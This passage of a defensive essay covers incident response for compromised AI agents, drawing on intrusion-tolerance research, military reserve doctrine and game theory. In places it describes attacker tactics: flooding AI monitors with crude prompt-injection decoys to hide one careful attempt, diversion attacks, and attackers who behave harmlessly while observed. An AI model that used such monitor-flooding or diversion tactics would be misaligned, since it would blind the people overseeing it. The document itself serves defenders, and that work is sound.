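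For example, suppose the payments agent had no monitor, a 5 percent chance per hour of becoming compromised, and an instant reset that cost 10 units and always worked. Resetting it every five hours would give the lowest average cost, about 3.9 units an hour. Resetting it every hour would cost 10 units an hour, and never resetting it would eventually cost nearly 20.

### A test of when to recover a machine

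Hammar and Stadler built their policy into a system called TOLERANCE and tested it on 13 servers. The servers ran copies of one web service, and a client accepted an answer only when enough copies agreed on it. Ten versions of the software contained different weaknesses, such as a guessable password or a known bug, and the attacker had a scripted intrusion for each. After taking over a copy, the attacker chose at random whether to behave normally, stay silent or send random messages.

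Each server had a controller that read security alerts once a minute and estimated the probability that the server's copy was compromised. The researchers had first used 25,000 samples to measure how alerts differ between healthy and compromised copies. When the probability passed the threshold, the controller replaced the copy with a randomly chosen version and loaded the new version's data from other copies.

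They compared this with three simpler policies, running each 20 times. The results below are for systems that started with three servers. "Available" means that the service could tolerate the number of copies that had crashed or become compromised.

| Policy | Time available | Minutes from compromise to recovery | Frequency of recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Reset every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 0.04 |
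| Reset every 25 minutes and add a server after heavy alerts | 94% | 6.6 | 0.03 |
| Never reset | 8% | no recovery | 0 |

TOLERANCE's recovery times for compromised copies were about three to six times shorter than those of the policies that scheduled resets every 15 or 25 minutes, not ten times shorter as the paper's text suggests. It also reset copies more than twice as often as the 25-minute schedules, which explains part of its advantage. The fairest comparison is with resets every five minutes. TOLERANCE recovered copies sooner than that while resetting them less often, so the alerts clearly helped.

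The researchers also consider when to evict a server, but only one that has stopped reporting. A second controller treats such a server as crashed, removes it from the group, and adds a new one when the expected number of healthy servers falls too low. A compromised server that still reports gets another reset, however many times the attacker has retaken it. The researchers therefore give no rule for abandoning a compromised subsystem.

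Under Kreidl's formula for early resets, a reset cost of 10 units works out to 0.91 units a step if the attacker returns with probability 0.1, and about 4.7 if that probability is 0.9. This suggests that if the service is worth less per step than resetting costs, operators should shut it down until they have closed the attacker's way in.

The test conditions were also easier than those most companies would face with AI agents. The copies all did the same work, so the service could continue while one restarted. They ran different software, so the researchers could treat each intrusion as independent. The attacker could not reach the controllers or the alert system. A company whose agents do different jobs and share a model and a memory store has none of these advantages.

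### Policies that software learns

For larger systems, operators can use reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. It may need thousands of attempts, which nobody can make on a live system. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) notes that earlier response systems with a theoretical guarantee had been tested only mathematically or in simulation, and develops a more realistic way to test policies.

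*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes the resulting platform. Researchers build a virtual copy of the network, called a digital twin, and run real attacks and responses on it. They use the logs to fit a simpler simulation, train the software there, and test the learned policy on the twin. One attack can take several minutes on the twin but only milliseconds in the simulation. Hammar reports near-optimal results on four tasks, including deciding when to recover a machine and how many copies of a service to run. Because the tests ran on a copy, these results do not show how the policies would perform on a company's live network.

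The number of machines soon becomes a problem, because twenty machines that can each be safe or compromised have more than a million possible combinations. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) handles this by tracking a sample of the likely combinations, solving a simplified problem in advance, and improving that solution during the attack by looking ahead from the current situation.

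Other researchers use language models, which can write the commands as well as choose the response. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a small model to plan responses and reported recovery times up to 22 percent shorter than those of leading general-purpose models. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) uses a language model to guess the attacker's method and predict what will happen next. If new alerts differ from the prediction, the model revises its guess. This could help when an attack produces alerts that the operators' original estimates did not cover.

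*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a system in which a planning algorithm decides which machine to recover first. A small language model, trained on 68,000 past incidents, writes the commands and tests them on a digital twin. A compromised machine counts as safe only after six stages, from containing the attack to restoring the service. The planner also penalizes delay to every machine that has to wait, so it may start with a less valuable machine if that machine connects two compromised parts of the network.

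Gao and colleagues tested their system on a network of five servers against three kinds of attack. They report that it cut recovery time by 15.1 percent on average compared with leading language models and raised the recovery rate by 33.6 percent. This is encouraging, but five servers is a small test. The planner also estimates each server's probability of compromise separately, even though its model of the attack allows intruders to move from one server to another.

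*STAIR* (2026) tests defenders while the attack continues, which is closer to what operators under attack face. The evaluation used 50 runs of 500 steps for each method in CAGE4, a simulated network-defence exercise. Each defending agent could make at most 25 decisions per run. The STAIR planner, which uses a language model, did better than another planner using the same model. Random responses were not an effective defence, so being able to respond helped little without some judgement about where and how to respond.

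All these tests concern conventional computers, not compromised AI agents. Using a language model as the responder also adds a risk, because the model has to read logs that may contain text written by the attacker.

### Attackers who adapt to the policy

An attacker who knows about a fixed threshold may be able to exploit it. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) treat response as a game in which simulated attackers and defenders repeatedly improve their strategies against each other until neither can gain much by changing. The defender can move a machine to another part of the network, block or redirect its traffic, revoke access to it or shut it down.

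The researchers make the game manageable by splitting it into smaller games, one for each machine. Within each, they separate choosing a response from deciding when to use it. The best timing against a given attacker again follows a threshold rule. When they tested the learned strategies on a digital twin, the strategies came close to the point where neither side could gain by changing its strategy. But the method assumes that groups of machines serving different purposes are isolated from each other, which would not be true of agents that share a memory store.

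TOLERANCE has no such protection against an adaptive attacker. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could flood it with false alerts and trigger unnecessary recoveries. Only a limited number of copies can restart at once, so the attacker could keep the system busy resetting healthy copies while a compromised one waits.

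## Reserves and diversionary attacks

An attacker can also set off an alarm at one agent to draw analysts away from another. The square-root split does not account for this. Armies guard against such diversions by keeping some troops in reserve.

### When to commit a reserve

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Exploiting Success and Finishing*, a chapter of its tactics manual, defines a reserve as combat power that a commander initially withholds to influence later action. The more uncertain the situation, the larger the reserve should be. Commanders use it for opportunities as well as crises, and if they use it in a crisis, they should build another as fast as they can.

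The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) says a defensive plan should be able to succeed without the reserve. The reserve will most likely counterattack, but it may also block an enemy who has broken through, relieve exhausted units or cover a retreat. Defenders usually face a stronger enemy and struggle to spare troops, yet the Army expects commanders at every level down to the battalion to keep a reserve.

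The company's 6-4-2 split leaves no hours in reserve. If it held back three of the 12 hours and divided the other nine in the same proportions, its expected loss would rise from 17 units to 18, even if it never used the three hours. The increase is small because the last hours spent on each agent were achieving little.

Holding back a whole team lets more misuse through. Suppose the company has one team, which stops all misuse wherever it works but cannot leave once it has started. The attack will last T hours. If the team goes to customer service now, it saves 10 units an hour. If it waits an hour, it loses the first 10 units but can then go to payments and save 20 an hour if the attacker has turned up there. Waiting is better if the probability that the attacker turns up at payments is above 1 / (T − 1), which is one half for a three-hour attack and one tenth for an eleven-hour attack.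 If the team could leave customer service at any time without loss, the company would have no reason to hold it back.

Soldiers also learn to reinforce success and not failure. The Army's manual uses the phrase "reinforce success" about attacks. Once attackers have opened a gap in the enemy's line, they should send more forces through it before the enemy can react. Using reserves to seal a breach is consistent with this advice, even though the defence has just failed there, because it protects everything behind the line. The defender may do this without recovering the lost position. In both cases, the commander sends the reserve where it will change the outcome most.

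In November 1943, American marines invaded the Pacific island of Tarawa, and two regiments got stuck on the landing beaches. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, General Julian Smith landed a battalion from his reserve at the western end of the island, and it attacked the Japanese fortifications from the flank. This helped the stalled regiments without sending more men onto their beaches, and the marines secured the island within 48 hours.

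Similarly, analysts are sealing a breach when they revoke the customer-service agent's access to payment records, but they are reinforcing failure when they try again to evict the attacker from the agent by a method that has failed three times.

The U.S. Army says that units that cannot keep their defence intact must fall back or risk destruction. The senior commander has to state beforehand, in numbers, when troops who screen the main force and later join the reserve should disengage, whether at a certain strength, at a certain time or after a certain event. A company could copy this by deciding before an attack that its analysts will leave an agent after two failed attempts or 90 minutes.

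### Fighters for France, 1940

In May 1940, Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding commanded the fighters defending Britain. He needed at least 52 squadrons, according to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, an online copy of a chapter of the British official history. After Germany attacked in the west on 10 May, the Air Ministry sent four more squadrons to France, leaving him with 43 fit for front-line duty. Three days later it took another 32 Hurricanes, and on 14 May Paul Reynaud, the French prime minister, asked for ten more squadrons.

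The French wanted the fighters to support a counterattack that might restore their broken front. The British government doubted that any counterattack would be possible for several days, and the official historian adds that a counterattack would mainly have needed offensive weapons. Dowding expected the same aircraft to achieve more in Britain, where an early-warning and control system could direct them to the enemy. On 15 May he told the War Cabinet that at the current rate of loss Britain would soon run out of Hurricanes, and ministers refused the French request.

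They changed their minds the next day, as the news from France got worse, and sent eight half-squadrons. Dowding now had the equivalent of 36 or 37 squadrons, about 70 percent of his minimum. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, then asked from Paris for six more squadrons, but the available French airfields could take only three extra squadrons at a time. The War Cabinet therefore moved six squadrons to Kent. Three would fly to France each morning, and the other three would replace them at midday.

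In his letter of 16 May, Dowding asked the Air Council, which ran the air force, to state how many squadrons Britain would need if France fell. He also wanted a policy of sending no more fighters to France once the force was down to that number, according to the RAF Museum's *Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding's "No more fighters to France" letter*. He warned that Britain would be defeated too if its fighters were "drained away in desperate attempts to remedy the situation in France".

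The letter did not stop the reinforcements at once. Churchill ruled on 19 May that no more fighter squadrons would leave, and the War Cabinet confirmed this the next day, when most of those in France were already flying home. But Dowding could argue from a number set before the crisis, because he had been citing the same minimum of 52 squadrons for eight months. In his own account, printed in The Gazette, he recalls a letter of September 1939 that gave this figure as the Air Staff's estimate. According to the same account, Air Ministry staff also calculated that autumn that three months of fighting might cut the force to 26 squadrons.

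The fighters kept at home still helped the army in France. On 27 May, 16 squadrons flew 287 sorties over north-east France, many to protect the evacuation from Dunkirk, and lost 14 aircraft. Nobody can show that ten more squadrons would have failed to save France, but the shortage of airfields alone makes it doubtful that they could have fought effectively.

### Singapore, 1942

Singapore, at the southern tip of Malaya, was a British naval base and part of what the Allies called the Malay Barrier. Japan invaded Malaya in December 1941. Farrell's *By the Seat of the Pants* describes how Churchill wanted a new Allied command to hold the barrier and keep Japan from overrunning the region.

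Reinforcements for Malaya had to travel a long way. On Christmas Day, Churchill told John Curtin, the Australian prime minister, in *Cablegram Winch 12* (1941) that he was diverting the 18th British Division, then rounding the Cape of Good Hope, to Bombay and Ceylon. Its leading brigade would go straight to Singapore, and the 17th Indian Division would go to Malaya instead of Persia. In mid-January the commander in Malaya, General Arthur Percival, was still waiting for much of this help. His despatch in The Gazette lists an Indian brigade, an Australian machine-gun battalion and other troops due within ten days, and the rest of the 18th Division due towards the end of the month. The garrison surrendered on 15 February, so the last troops to arrive could have had little more than two weeks to affect the outcome.

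By then the defenders had used up much of the force they needed for a siege. On 12 January, Churchill told Curtin in *Cablegram Winch 7* (1942) that only the fortress and its immediate hinterland were vital. Of the equivalent of four divisions, the British had lost one and seen another mauled, and had gained a month or six weeks. Ten days later, Page told Curtin in *Cablegram P29* (1942) that an Indian brigade and two Australian battalions had been cut off, and that a special meeting in London had discussed what would follow a retreat to the island.

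More soldiers would probably not have saved Singapore. *Their Lousiest Hour*, a book review (Schwarz, 2005), reports that more than 85,000 troops surrendered there to a Japanese force of about 30,000. Churchill did not see how anyone could defend Malaya once Japan commanded the sea, and another infantry brigade could not have changed that. In the square-root model, Singapore had a very high ε, so each extra unit of effort improved its prospects very little.

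The reinforcements also left gaps elsewhere. General Archibald Wavell, who commanded in India, wrote in a despatch in The London Gazette (1948) that troops he had counted on for Burma were going to Malaya instead. The Gazette also records that India had given up its Blenheim bombers and had no modern aircraft left, so it could offer Burma only six obsolete planes for coastal defence. The diverted troops might not have saved Burma. Wavell believed that even accepting two Chinese armies as soon as they were offered would not have changed the result.

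Britain also had political reasons to keep fighting for Singapore. A history-forum post, *Winston Churchill*, quotes Curtin's warning of 23 January that Australians would regard an evacuation as "an inexcusable betrayal". The National Archives of Australia's *Defence Singapore correspondence Prime Minister John Curtin* puts the number of Australians who surrendered three weeks later at about 15,000. A company that has promised a customer never to switch off an agent may feel similar pressure, but the promise does not make the agent recoverable.

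### Bastogne, 1944

*The 101st Airborne Division's Defense of Bastogne* (Mitchell, 1986) describes Bastogne as a Belgian town where seven roads and a railway met. When German armies attacked through the Ardennes forest in December 1944, the American VIII Corps was holding an 88-mile front there. Its commander, General Troy Middleton, left the troops in the town one standing order, "Hold Bastogne." According to the Sons of Liberty Museum's *The Battle of Bastogne*, a copy of a chapter of the American official history, Middleton and General Anthony McAuliffe, who took charge of the defence, believed that the Germans needed the town to reach the roads further west.

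Middleton's armoured reserve was small. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *VIII Corps Attempts To Delay the Enemy* lists one battalion each of infantry, tanks and artillery, with some attached units. On 17 December, Middleton's superior therefore tried to obtain the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions, according to Gutierrez the only two reserve divisions Supreme Headquarters had left on the continent. The first regiment of the 101st moved out east of Bastogne on 19 December.

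The help arrived just in time to hold the town, but not to keep its roads open. Marshall's *Bastogne* (1946) reports that the defenders were outnumbered and surrounded for five days. On 26 December, Third Army tanks attacking from the south reached them. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *The Third Army Offensive* notes that only armed convoys could use the road they opened at first, and that German troops still blocked the main highways on either side.

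Committing the airborne divisions used up the supreme commander's reserve on the continent, which was a serious risk in the middle of a German offensive. The Allies could take that risk because the Third Army could provide another force. Singapore, by contrast, had no army nearby that could break a siege. If the Third Army had arrived two weeks later, historians might now describe Bastogne as another case of reinforcements wasted on a losing position.

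The American front was collapsing when the 101st arrived, and Middleton was sealing a breach at a place the enemy needed. This was hardly reinforcing success in the usual sense. The National Archives quotes McAuliffe telling his men that by holding Bastogne they assured the success of the Allied armies, but he was encouraging surrounded troops, not giving a neutral assessment. The Archives also puts American deaths in the whole battle at 19,276, but that figure does not show how many lives were lost or saved by holding the town.

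The three cases show that a position's condition is a poor guide to whether to reinforce it, though so few cases, all famous and with known outcomes, cannot prove a rule. Bastogne and Singapore were both in serious trouble, but at Bastogne the reinforcements arrived before the enemy took the town, blocked roads the enemy needed and had a relief force coming.

### Giving up a flooded compartment

A warship's crew faces a smaller version of this choice when the hull has a hole in it. Watertight walls called bulkheads divide the ship so that it can stay afloat with some compartments flooded. The crew first sets a flooding boundary by closing the doors, hatches and valves around the damage, bracing the bulkheads with timber or steel, and checking the neighbouring compartments for leaks.

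The crew may then try to plug the hole and pump out the water, but water often comes in faster than they can pump it out. A hole 30 centimetres across and four metres below the waterline at first lets in more than 20 tonnes of water a minute. If a portable pump removes one tonne a minute, five pumps only delay the flooding slightly. The same five pumps could keep the next compartment dry if it leaked at three tonnes a minute. Until the crew can plug the hole, they should give up the flooded compartment and work at its boundary.

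The pumps in the flooded compartment achieve almost nothing until they can match the inflow, and then they save it. The square-root model assumes smoothly diminishing returns instead. Defending a compromised agent may work the same way as pumping. If the attacker can restore access in ten minutes and analysts need half an hour to remove it, adding a little effort is useless, and the company should either add enough to remove access faster than the attacker can restore it or spend the effort elsewhere.

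An attacker can get out of a contained agent through a key that somebody forgot to revoke, just as water gets past a ship's bulkhead through badly sealed pipe and cable openings. The ship's crew therefore keeps people watching the dry side of the bulkhead, even while the flooded side looks more urgent, and the uncompromised parts of an AI system need monitoring for the same reason.

### A game with two targets

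An attacker may choose where to strike in order to deceive the defender. A U.S. Army manual describes a "diversion force" that attacks in one place to draw attention from the force making the main effort. Game theorists model the choice of where to send forces with Colonel Blotto games, which the French mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. In these games, two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

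In such a game, an opponent can exploit a predictable division. If the company always put four of its 12 hours on each of its three agents, an attacker with 12 hours could put six on each of two agents and win both. An attacker who always did this would soon lose to a defender who noticed the pattern. Both sides therefore do best to vary their choices unpredictably.

A simpler game fits the running example. The company has one team, which it cannot split. In the next hour the attacker will try to misuse either the customer-service agent, which is already compromised, or the payments agent. Neither side sees the other's choice. The team prevents all loss if it is protecting the agent the attacker chooses, and otherwise prevents none.

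| Loss to the company | Attacker strikes customer service | Attacker strikes payments |
|---|---|---|
| Team at customer service | 0 | 20 |
| Team at payments | 10 | 0 |

If the company always sends the team to the compromised agent, the attacker strikes payments and the company loses 20 units. If it always guards payments, it loses 10. To do better, let x be the probability that the team goes to customer service. A strike there then costs 10(1 − x) on average, and a strike on payments costs 20x. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the company should make them equal:

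10(1 − x) = 20x, which gives x = 1/3.

The team should therefore go to the compromised agent one time in three and to payments two times in three. The expected loss is then 6.7 units, whichever target the attacker chooses.

The attacker's best strategy is to strike customer service two-thirds of the time, even though it is the less valuable target, because the team is usually guarding payments. The company would then see most strikes hit the agent the team wasn't guarding, and might mistakenly conclude that it was guarding the wrong one.

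This seems to conflict with the earlier split, which gave customer service half of the hours. That calculation treated the alarm as reliable evidence of where the attacker was. In the game, the attacker knows how the company responds to alarms and chooses a target accordingly. The team should therefore give little weight to an alarm that an attacker can trigger without losing anything when deciding where to go. An alarm the attacker would have preferred to avoid, such as one for stolen money, is better evidence.

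Several changes to the game matter in practice:

- If the attacker can see where the team is working, varying its location no longer helps. The company should guard payments and accept a loss of 10. Secrecy is worth 3.3 units here, which is a good reason not to discuss the response in a channel that a compromised agent can read.
- If the team prevents only 80 percent of the loss where it works, it should visit customer service one time in four, and the expected loss is 8. If it prevents half or less, it should always guard payments.
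- If the reporting agent, with a possible loss of 10, is a third target, the team should guard payments 60 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent. The expected loss is again 8.
- If the company first contains the customer-service agent, as in the earlier example, so that misuse costs 2.5 units instead of 10, the team should go there only one time in nine. The expected loss falls to 2.2, not counting the service lost.

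Containment therefore reduces the value of the diversion as well as the damage from the compromised agent. The game also assumes the attacker can strike only one agent at a time. An attacker who can strike both at once does not need to bluff, and the company's best option is then to guard payments and lose 10.

### Denial-of-service attacks on banks

Criminals have used this kind of diversion against banks. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send so much traffic to a website that ordinary customers cannot use it. The Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates American national banks, warned in *Alert 2012-16* (December 2012) that some groups were using DDoS attacks to divert bank resources while other online attacks enabled fraud or data theft. CU Times' *Threat of the Week DDoS May Camouflage Larceny* (2012) quotes the regulator as also warning that the flood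 of traffic could come just before, during or after the theft. The flood could also deprive the bank of information by stopping customers from reporting fraud, and it could block the bank's warnings to them.

Computerworld's *Cyber thieves using DDoS distract banks victims from spotting fraud* reports the FBI's description of one such scheme. The thieves sent emails that appeared to come from a payments association and infected the victims' computers with a version of Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords. They used the passwords to transfer money, then attacked the bank's website so that its staff would be slow to notice the transfers and reverse them. The distraction only had to last until the money could no longer be recovered.

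A diversion can cost far less than the theft it hides. Tom's Guide's *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists* reports that criminals used a $200 toolkit called Dirt Jumper as a diversion. The security company Dell SecureWorks linked the toolkit to attempted transfers of up to $2.1 million.

It is harder to say how common such diversions were, and a bank under a DDoS attack could not assume that someone was also robbing it. The security analyst Avivah Litan told reporters that at least three banks, which she did not name, had suffered such diversions over several months. She saw no connection with the better-known attacks on large American banks around that time. The FFIEC's *Joint Statement Distributed Denial of Service (DDoS) Cyber Attacks*, from a council of American bank regulators, likewise attributes a wave of attacks in late 2012 to politically motivated groups and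 describes diversion as occurring in other cases.

Tom's Guide relays advice that banks slow down money transfers during a DDoS attack. Slower transfers protect the likely target whether or not the attack is a diversion, and they require few staff. In the two-target game, if slower payments cut the possible loss at the payments agent from 20 units to 10, the expected loss would fall from 6.7 to 5. The company could have any serious alarm at customer service automatically lower the payments agent's spending limit. Honest customers would wait longer for their money, so the lower limit should expire unless somebody renews it.

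### Flooding the monitors

An attacker can also flood the monitors. In 2001, a program called Stick triggered false alarms in Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, by sending network traffic that matched Snort's attack patterns. With AI agents, an attacker could send many messages that look like crude prompt injections and hide one careful attempt among them.

False alarms make every alarm weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the customer-service alarm raised the probability of compromise from 0.5 to 0.9. If the attacker can push that monitor's false-alarm rate from 10 to 50 percent, the same alarm raises the probability only to 0.64. At 90 percent, a healthy agent sets off the alarm as often as a compromised one, so the probability stays at 0.5.

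The flood also creates a queue. Suppose the company's analysts can check 20 alerts an hour, in random order, and one of the 20 waiting alerts is real. They will find it after about half an hour on average. If the attacker adds 180 false alerts, the average wait is about five hours. If the real alert concerns the payments agent, the expected loss while it waits rises from about 10 units to about 100.

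Hiring more analysts is a poor answer, because the attacker can add alerts more easily than the company can add people. The company could reserve five of the 20 hourly checks for the payments agent, so that a flood of alerts at customer service wouldn't use them up. The attacker could flood the payments monitor as well, but that would draw attention to the agent it wanted the analysts to ignore. Grouping near-identical alerts also helps, if analysts still look at a few from each group, since an alert from a real attack may resemble the false ones.

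### Where the comparison with war fails

Operators can often rebuild an agent from a clean version, so they lose much less by abandoning a compromised copy than a commander loses by giving up a garrison. A commander may reasonably fight hard for a position because, like Dowding's Hurricanes or Churchill's divisions, it cannot be restored from a backup. Operators should usually fight for a running copy only if it holds something they cannot rebuild, such as unsaved work, or if customers would suffer badly while they replaced it.

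Bastogne mattered because German columns needed its roads. A compromised agent is rarely valuable in that way, since the operators can usually block an attacker's access through it by revoking a permission.

Reinforcing a compromised agent can also help the attacker, who may be able to use any extra computing power or wider permissions that operators grant to keep the service running. Analysts who work through the agent's own tools may receive false information from it. Operators should therefore add people and monitoring from outside the agent, and assign new machines to a clean replacement.

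Easy copying helps attackers too. A general who mounts a diversion has fewer troops for the main attack, but an attacker with automated tools may be able to run a hundred diversions and still attack payments at full strength. The defenders' analysts, like soldiers, get tired and can work in only one place at a time, and the company cannot make more of them during the attack.

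## Whether to watch the attacker before containing

Analysts who find an attacker in one agent rarely know at first what else the attacker can reach. They can contain that agent immediately, or watch the attacker for a while to look for other ways the attacker can get in.

### What a delay can gain

An attacker who loses one foothold may still have a copied key or instructions planted in a memory store. Alerted by the loss, the attacker may use these at once, hide them better or add more. Responders who expect this sometimes prefer a coordinated eviction, in which they find as many footholds as they can, prepare to close them, and then close them all at about the same time. *A Model-Based Approach for Quantitative Decision-Making in Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Nguyen, Palani and Nicol, 2022) cites a 2020 report from regulators of the American power grid for the point that a quick response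 may not be the best one.

A hasty shutdown can also destroy evidence. *Understanding NIST SP 800-61*, a guide from the security vendor NETSCOUT, describes two hypothetical companies hit by ransomware. One reboots its infected servers, which wipes the evidence in their memory. It never finds the cause, and the attacker strikes again weeks later. The other isolates the infected part of its network but leaves the machines on.

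The second company contained the attack at once and still kept its evidence, so the example supports avoiding a reboot rather than delaying containment. With an AI agent, analysts should copy its memory, the text it was working on and the record of its tool calls before they shut it down. They may not get another chance to collect this evidence, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 expected this variation to make incidents hard to reproduce. Copying might justify delaying containment by minutes, but only the search for hidden footholds could justify a delay of hours.

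### What a delay can cost

While analysts watch, the attacker can keep issuing false refunds or move on to the payments agent. The attacker may also notice that it is being watched and behave harmlessly until the analysts stop. Watching takes analysts away from searching the other agents, where they might have found the hidden foothold sooner. If customers lose money in the meantime, the company will have to explain why it knowingly left the attacker in place.

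Two exercises by CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, suggest that the value of watching depends on how far the attacker has got. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how the agency's staff simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, the defenders caught and isolated the first intrusion attempt, and CISA's team could continue only by assuming that a breach had already happened. Delaying containment would probably have taught these defenders little, since the attackers had no other foothold.

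At the other organisation, the team took over several workstations, gained wider privileges and reached other systems without the defenders noticing. If the defenders had found one of those workstations and isolated only that one, they would have alerted the team and left most of its access intact. Neither exercise tested a deliberate delay, so they do not show how long defenders should watch.

### Official advice since 2012

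The main American guide to handling incidents is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, first published in 2004 according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When NIST drafted the second revision, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), it was worried about patient intruders. Route Fifty's *New, stealthy threats change best responses to cyberattack* (2012) quotes the draft on attackers who gather information over long periods before they steal data. Against an intruder who takes months, an extra day of observation may add little harm.

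Even so, the 2012 revision warned that delayed containment is dangerous. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, a compliance guide, lists its six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident:

- the damage or theft that could result
- the need to preserve evidence
- the need to keep services available
- the time and resources that containment takes
- how completely it would work
- how long the solution would last

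These criteria cover most of what a company would lose by acting too early or too late. They leave out the chance of discovering another foothold, which is the main reason to wait.

NIST replaced this edition in 2025 with the third revision, its current guide. Nelson describes the new guide as a profile of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, which makes incident response part of an organisation's whole security strategy instead of a separate function. The guide contains no formula for deciding when a delay has lasted too long.

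The response to the SolarWinds intrusion combined immediate disconnection with a coordinated eviction. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program, and used it to enter American government agencies and companies. That December, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect affected copies of Orion at once, and told those with the skills to do so to copy the machines' memory first. Disconnecting Orion could not remove intruders who had already gained other access. In 2021, CISA published separate guidance for networks where this had happened, with three phases: investigate and prepare, evict the intruders, then check that the eviction had worked.

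The same order of work would suit many AI systems. Operators can close a known dangerous route while they prepare to remove whatever else the attacker holds. They can sometimes close a foothold without finding it. If the company in the running example replaced every credential its three agents use, any stolen key would stop working, including those nobody knew were stolen. Poisoned memory would survive, and the agents would be out of service for a while, but this may still do less harm than watching the attacker for several hours.

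### A stopping rule

Nguyen and colleagues treat the choice between investigating and containing as a calculation. They estimate the probability that each machine on a network is compromised, then work out which machines to isolate to minimize the expected damage. Analysts should investigate further if they expect the results to reduce that damage. On a model of a campus network, the best plan was to isolate all but two machines. In another test, the expected damage was 169 if the defenders contained at once and 161 if they first spent up to five units of time on the most useful checks.

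But the version they tested assumes that the attack does not progress while analysts investigate. More information can then never make the expected result worse, so the advice amounts to investigating until the time or the available checks run out. The researchers also outline a version in which the attack spreads over time. Operators need that version because they must count the harm that occurs while they investigate.

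A simple rule does this one hour at a time. The company should watch for another hour only while

p × L > h + c.

Here p is the chance that the hour of watching reveals a hidden foothold, and L is the loss the foothold would otherwise cause. h is the expected harm from leaving the attacker's known access open for the hour, and c is the cost of the analysts' time.

Suppose an hour of watching has a 10 percent chance of revealing a foothold that would otherwise cause a loss of 100 units. Watching also carries a 2 percent risk of losing 300 units, and the analysts cost 2 units. The expected benefit is 10 units and the expected cost is 6 + 2 = 8, so the company should watch. If the risk is 4 percent, the expected cost rises to 12 + 2 = 14, and the company should contain the attacker immediately.

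Watching first is better only if the risk is below about 2.7 percent, and few companies could estimate a risk that precisely. A mistake near that threshold makes little difference on average, because watching and containing immediately have almost the same expected result. But a company that mistook a 10 percent risk for a 2 percent one would expect to lose 22 units by watching.

The most likely error is to set p too high. It should cover only discoveries that the company would miss if it contained now, since analysts can still search the logs and the other agents afterwards. If that search would have found the foothold in time in four out of ten cases, watching adds 6 percentage points to the chance of finding it. The company would then gain 6 units by watching and lose 8, so it should contain.

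Each hour of watching without a discovery also lowers the chance of making one in the next hour. Suppose the company thinks a hidden foothold is equally likely to exist or not, and that an hour of watching would reveal an existing one 20 percent of the time. The chance of a discovery in the first hour is then the original 10 percent. If that hour reveals nothing, the probability that the foothold exists falls to 44 percent by Bayes' rule, and the next hour is worth 8.9 units. After two hours without a discovery, the probability is 39 percent and another hour is worth only 7.8 units, less than the 8 the company loses by watching, so it should stop.

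A company that looks only one hour ahead may stop watching too early. Suppose analysts suspect that an attacker's hidden program runs only once a night and is due in the second hour from now. Watching for the first hour has no chance of revealing it, but watching for the second has a 40 percent chance. The benefit of watching for both hours is 40 units and the loss is about 16, so the company should wait for the program to run. It should also decide beforehand when to stop watching, because analysts can always think of another event to wait for.

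Operators can also make watching safer, for example by quietly lowering the agent's spending limit. If this reduced the possible loss from 300 units to 100, an hour of watching at a 4 percent risk would cost 6 units instead of 14. Watching would again be worthwhile, provided the attacker didn't notice the change. Finding a foothold can be worth more than 100 units if it also exposes a weakness in a component that several agents share.

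### How faster attacks shorten the watch

American officials expect attackers to get faster. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that attackers are using AI to automate every stage of an intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at the May workshop said that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Because these warnings are not measurements, a company would have to estimate its own hourly risk, preferably from exercises on its own system.

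The table applies the rule to the same uncertain foothold at different levels of risk. The possible loss stays at 300 units and the analysts still cost 2 units an hour.

| Risk of the loss in each hour | Cost of watching for an hour | Longest worthwhile watch without a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 8 | 2 hours |
| 2.5% | 9.5 | 1 hour |
| 4% | 14 | None |

A small increase in the attacker's speed can thus remove most of the useful delay. Quadrupling the risk from 1 to 4 percent an hour removes the case for watching at all, rather than just cutting the watch to a quarter of its length.

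A faster attacker may also reveal footholds sooner, but only if the defenders can keep up. If the attacker worked ten times as fast as in the original example, automated monitors that kept pace could gain the same 10 percent chance of a discovery in six minutes, at the same 2 percent risk. The benefit would be 10 units and the cost about 6.2. Analysts who still needed an hour would run a risk of about 18 percent, for a total cost of about 57 units. Watching a fast attacker therefore makes sense only if software does most of the watching and the company can contain the agent within minutes of a bad sign.

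Slow decisions give the attacker extra time, just as a deliberate watch does. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes a possible exercise in which the security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. The company in the running example could lose an hour this way without learning anything. FedScoop also reports that the FBI wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A faster warning helps only if the recipient has someone ready to act on it.

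### Automatic shutdown in the October 2026 practices

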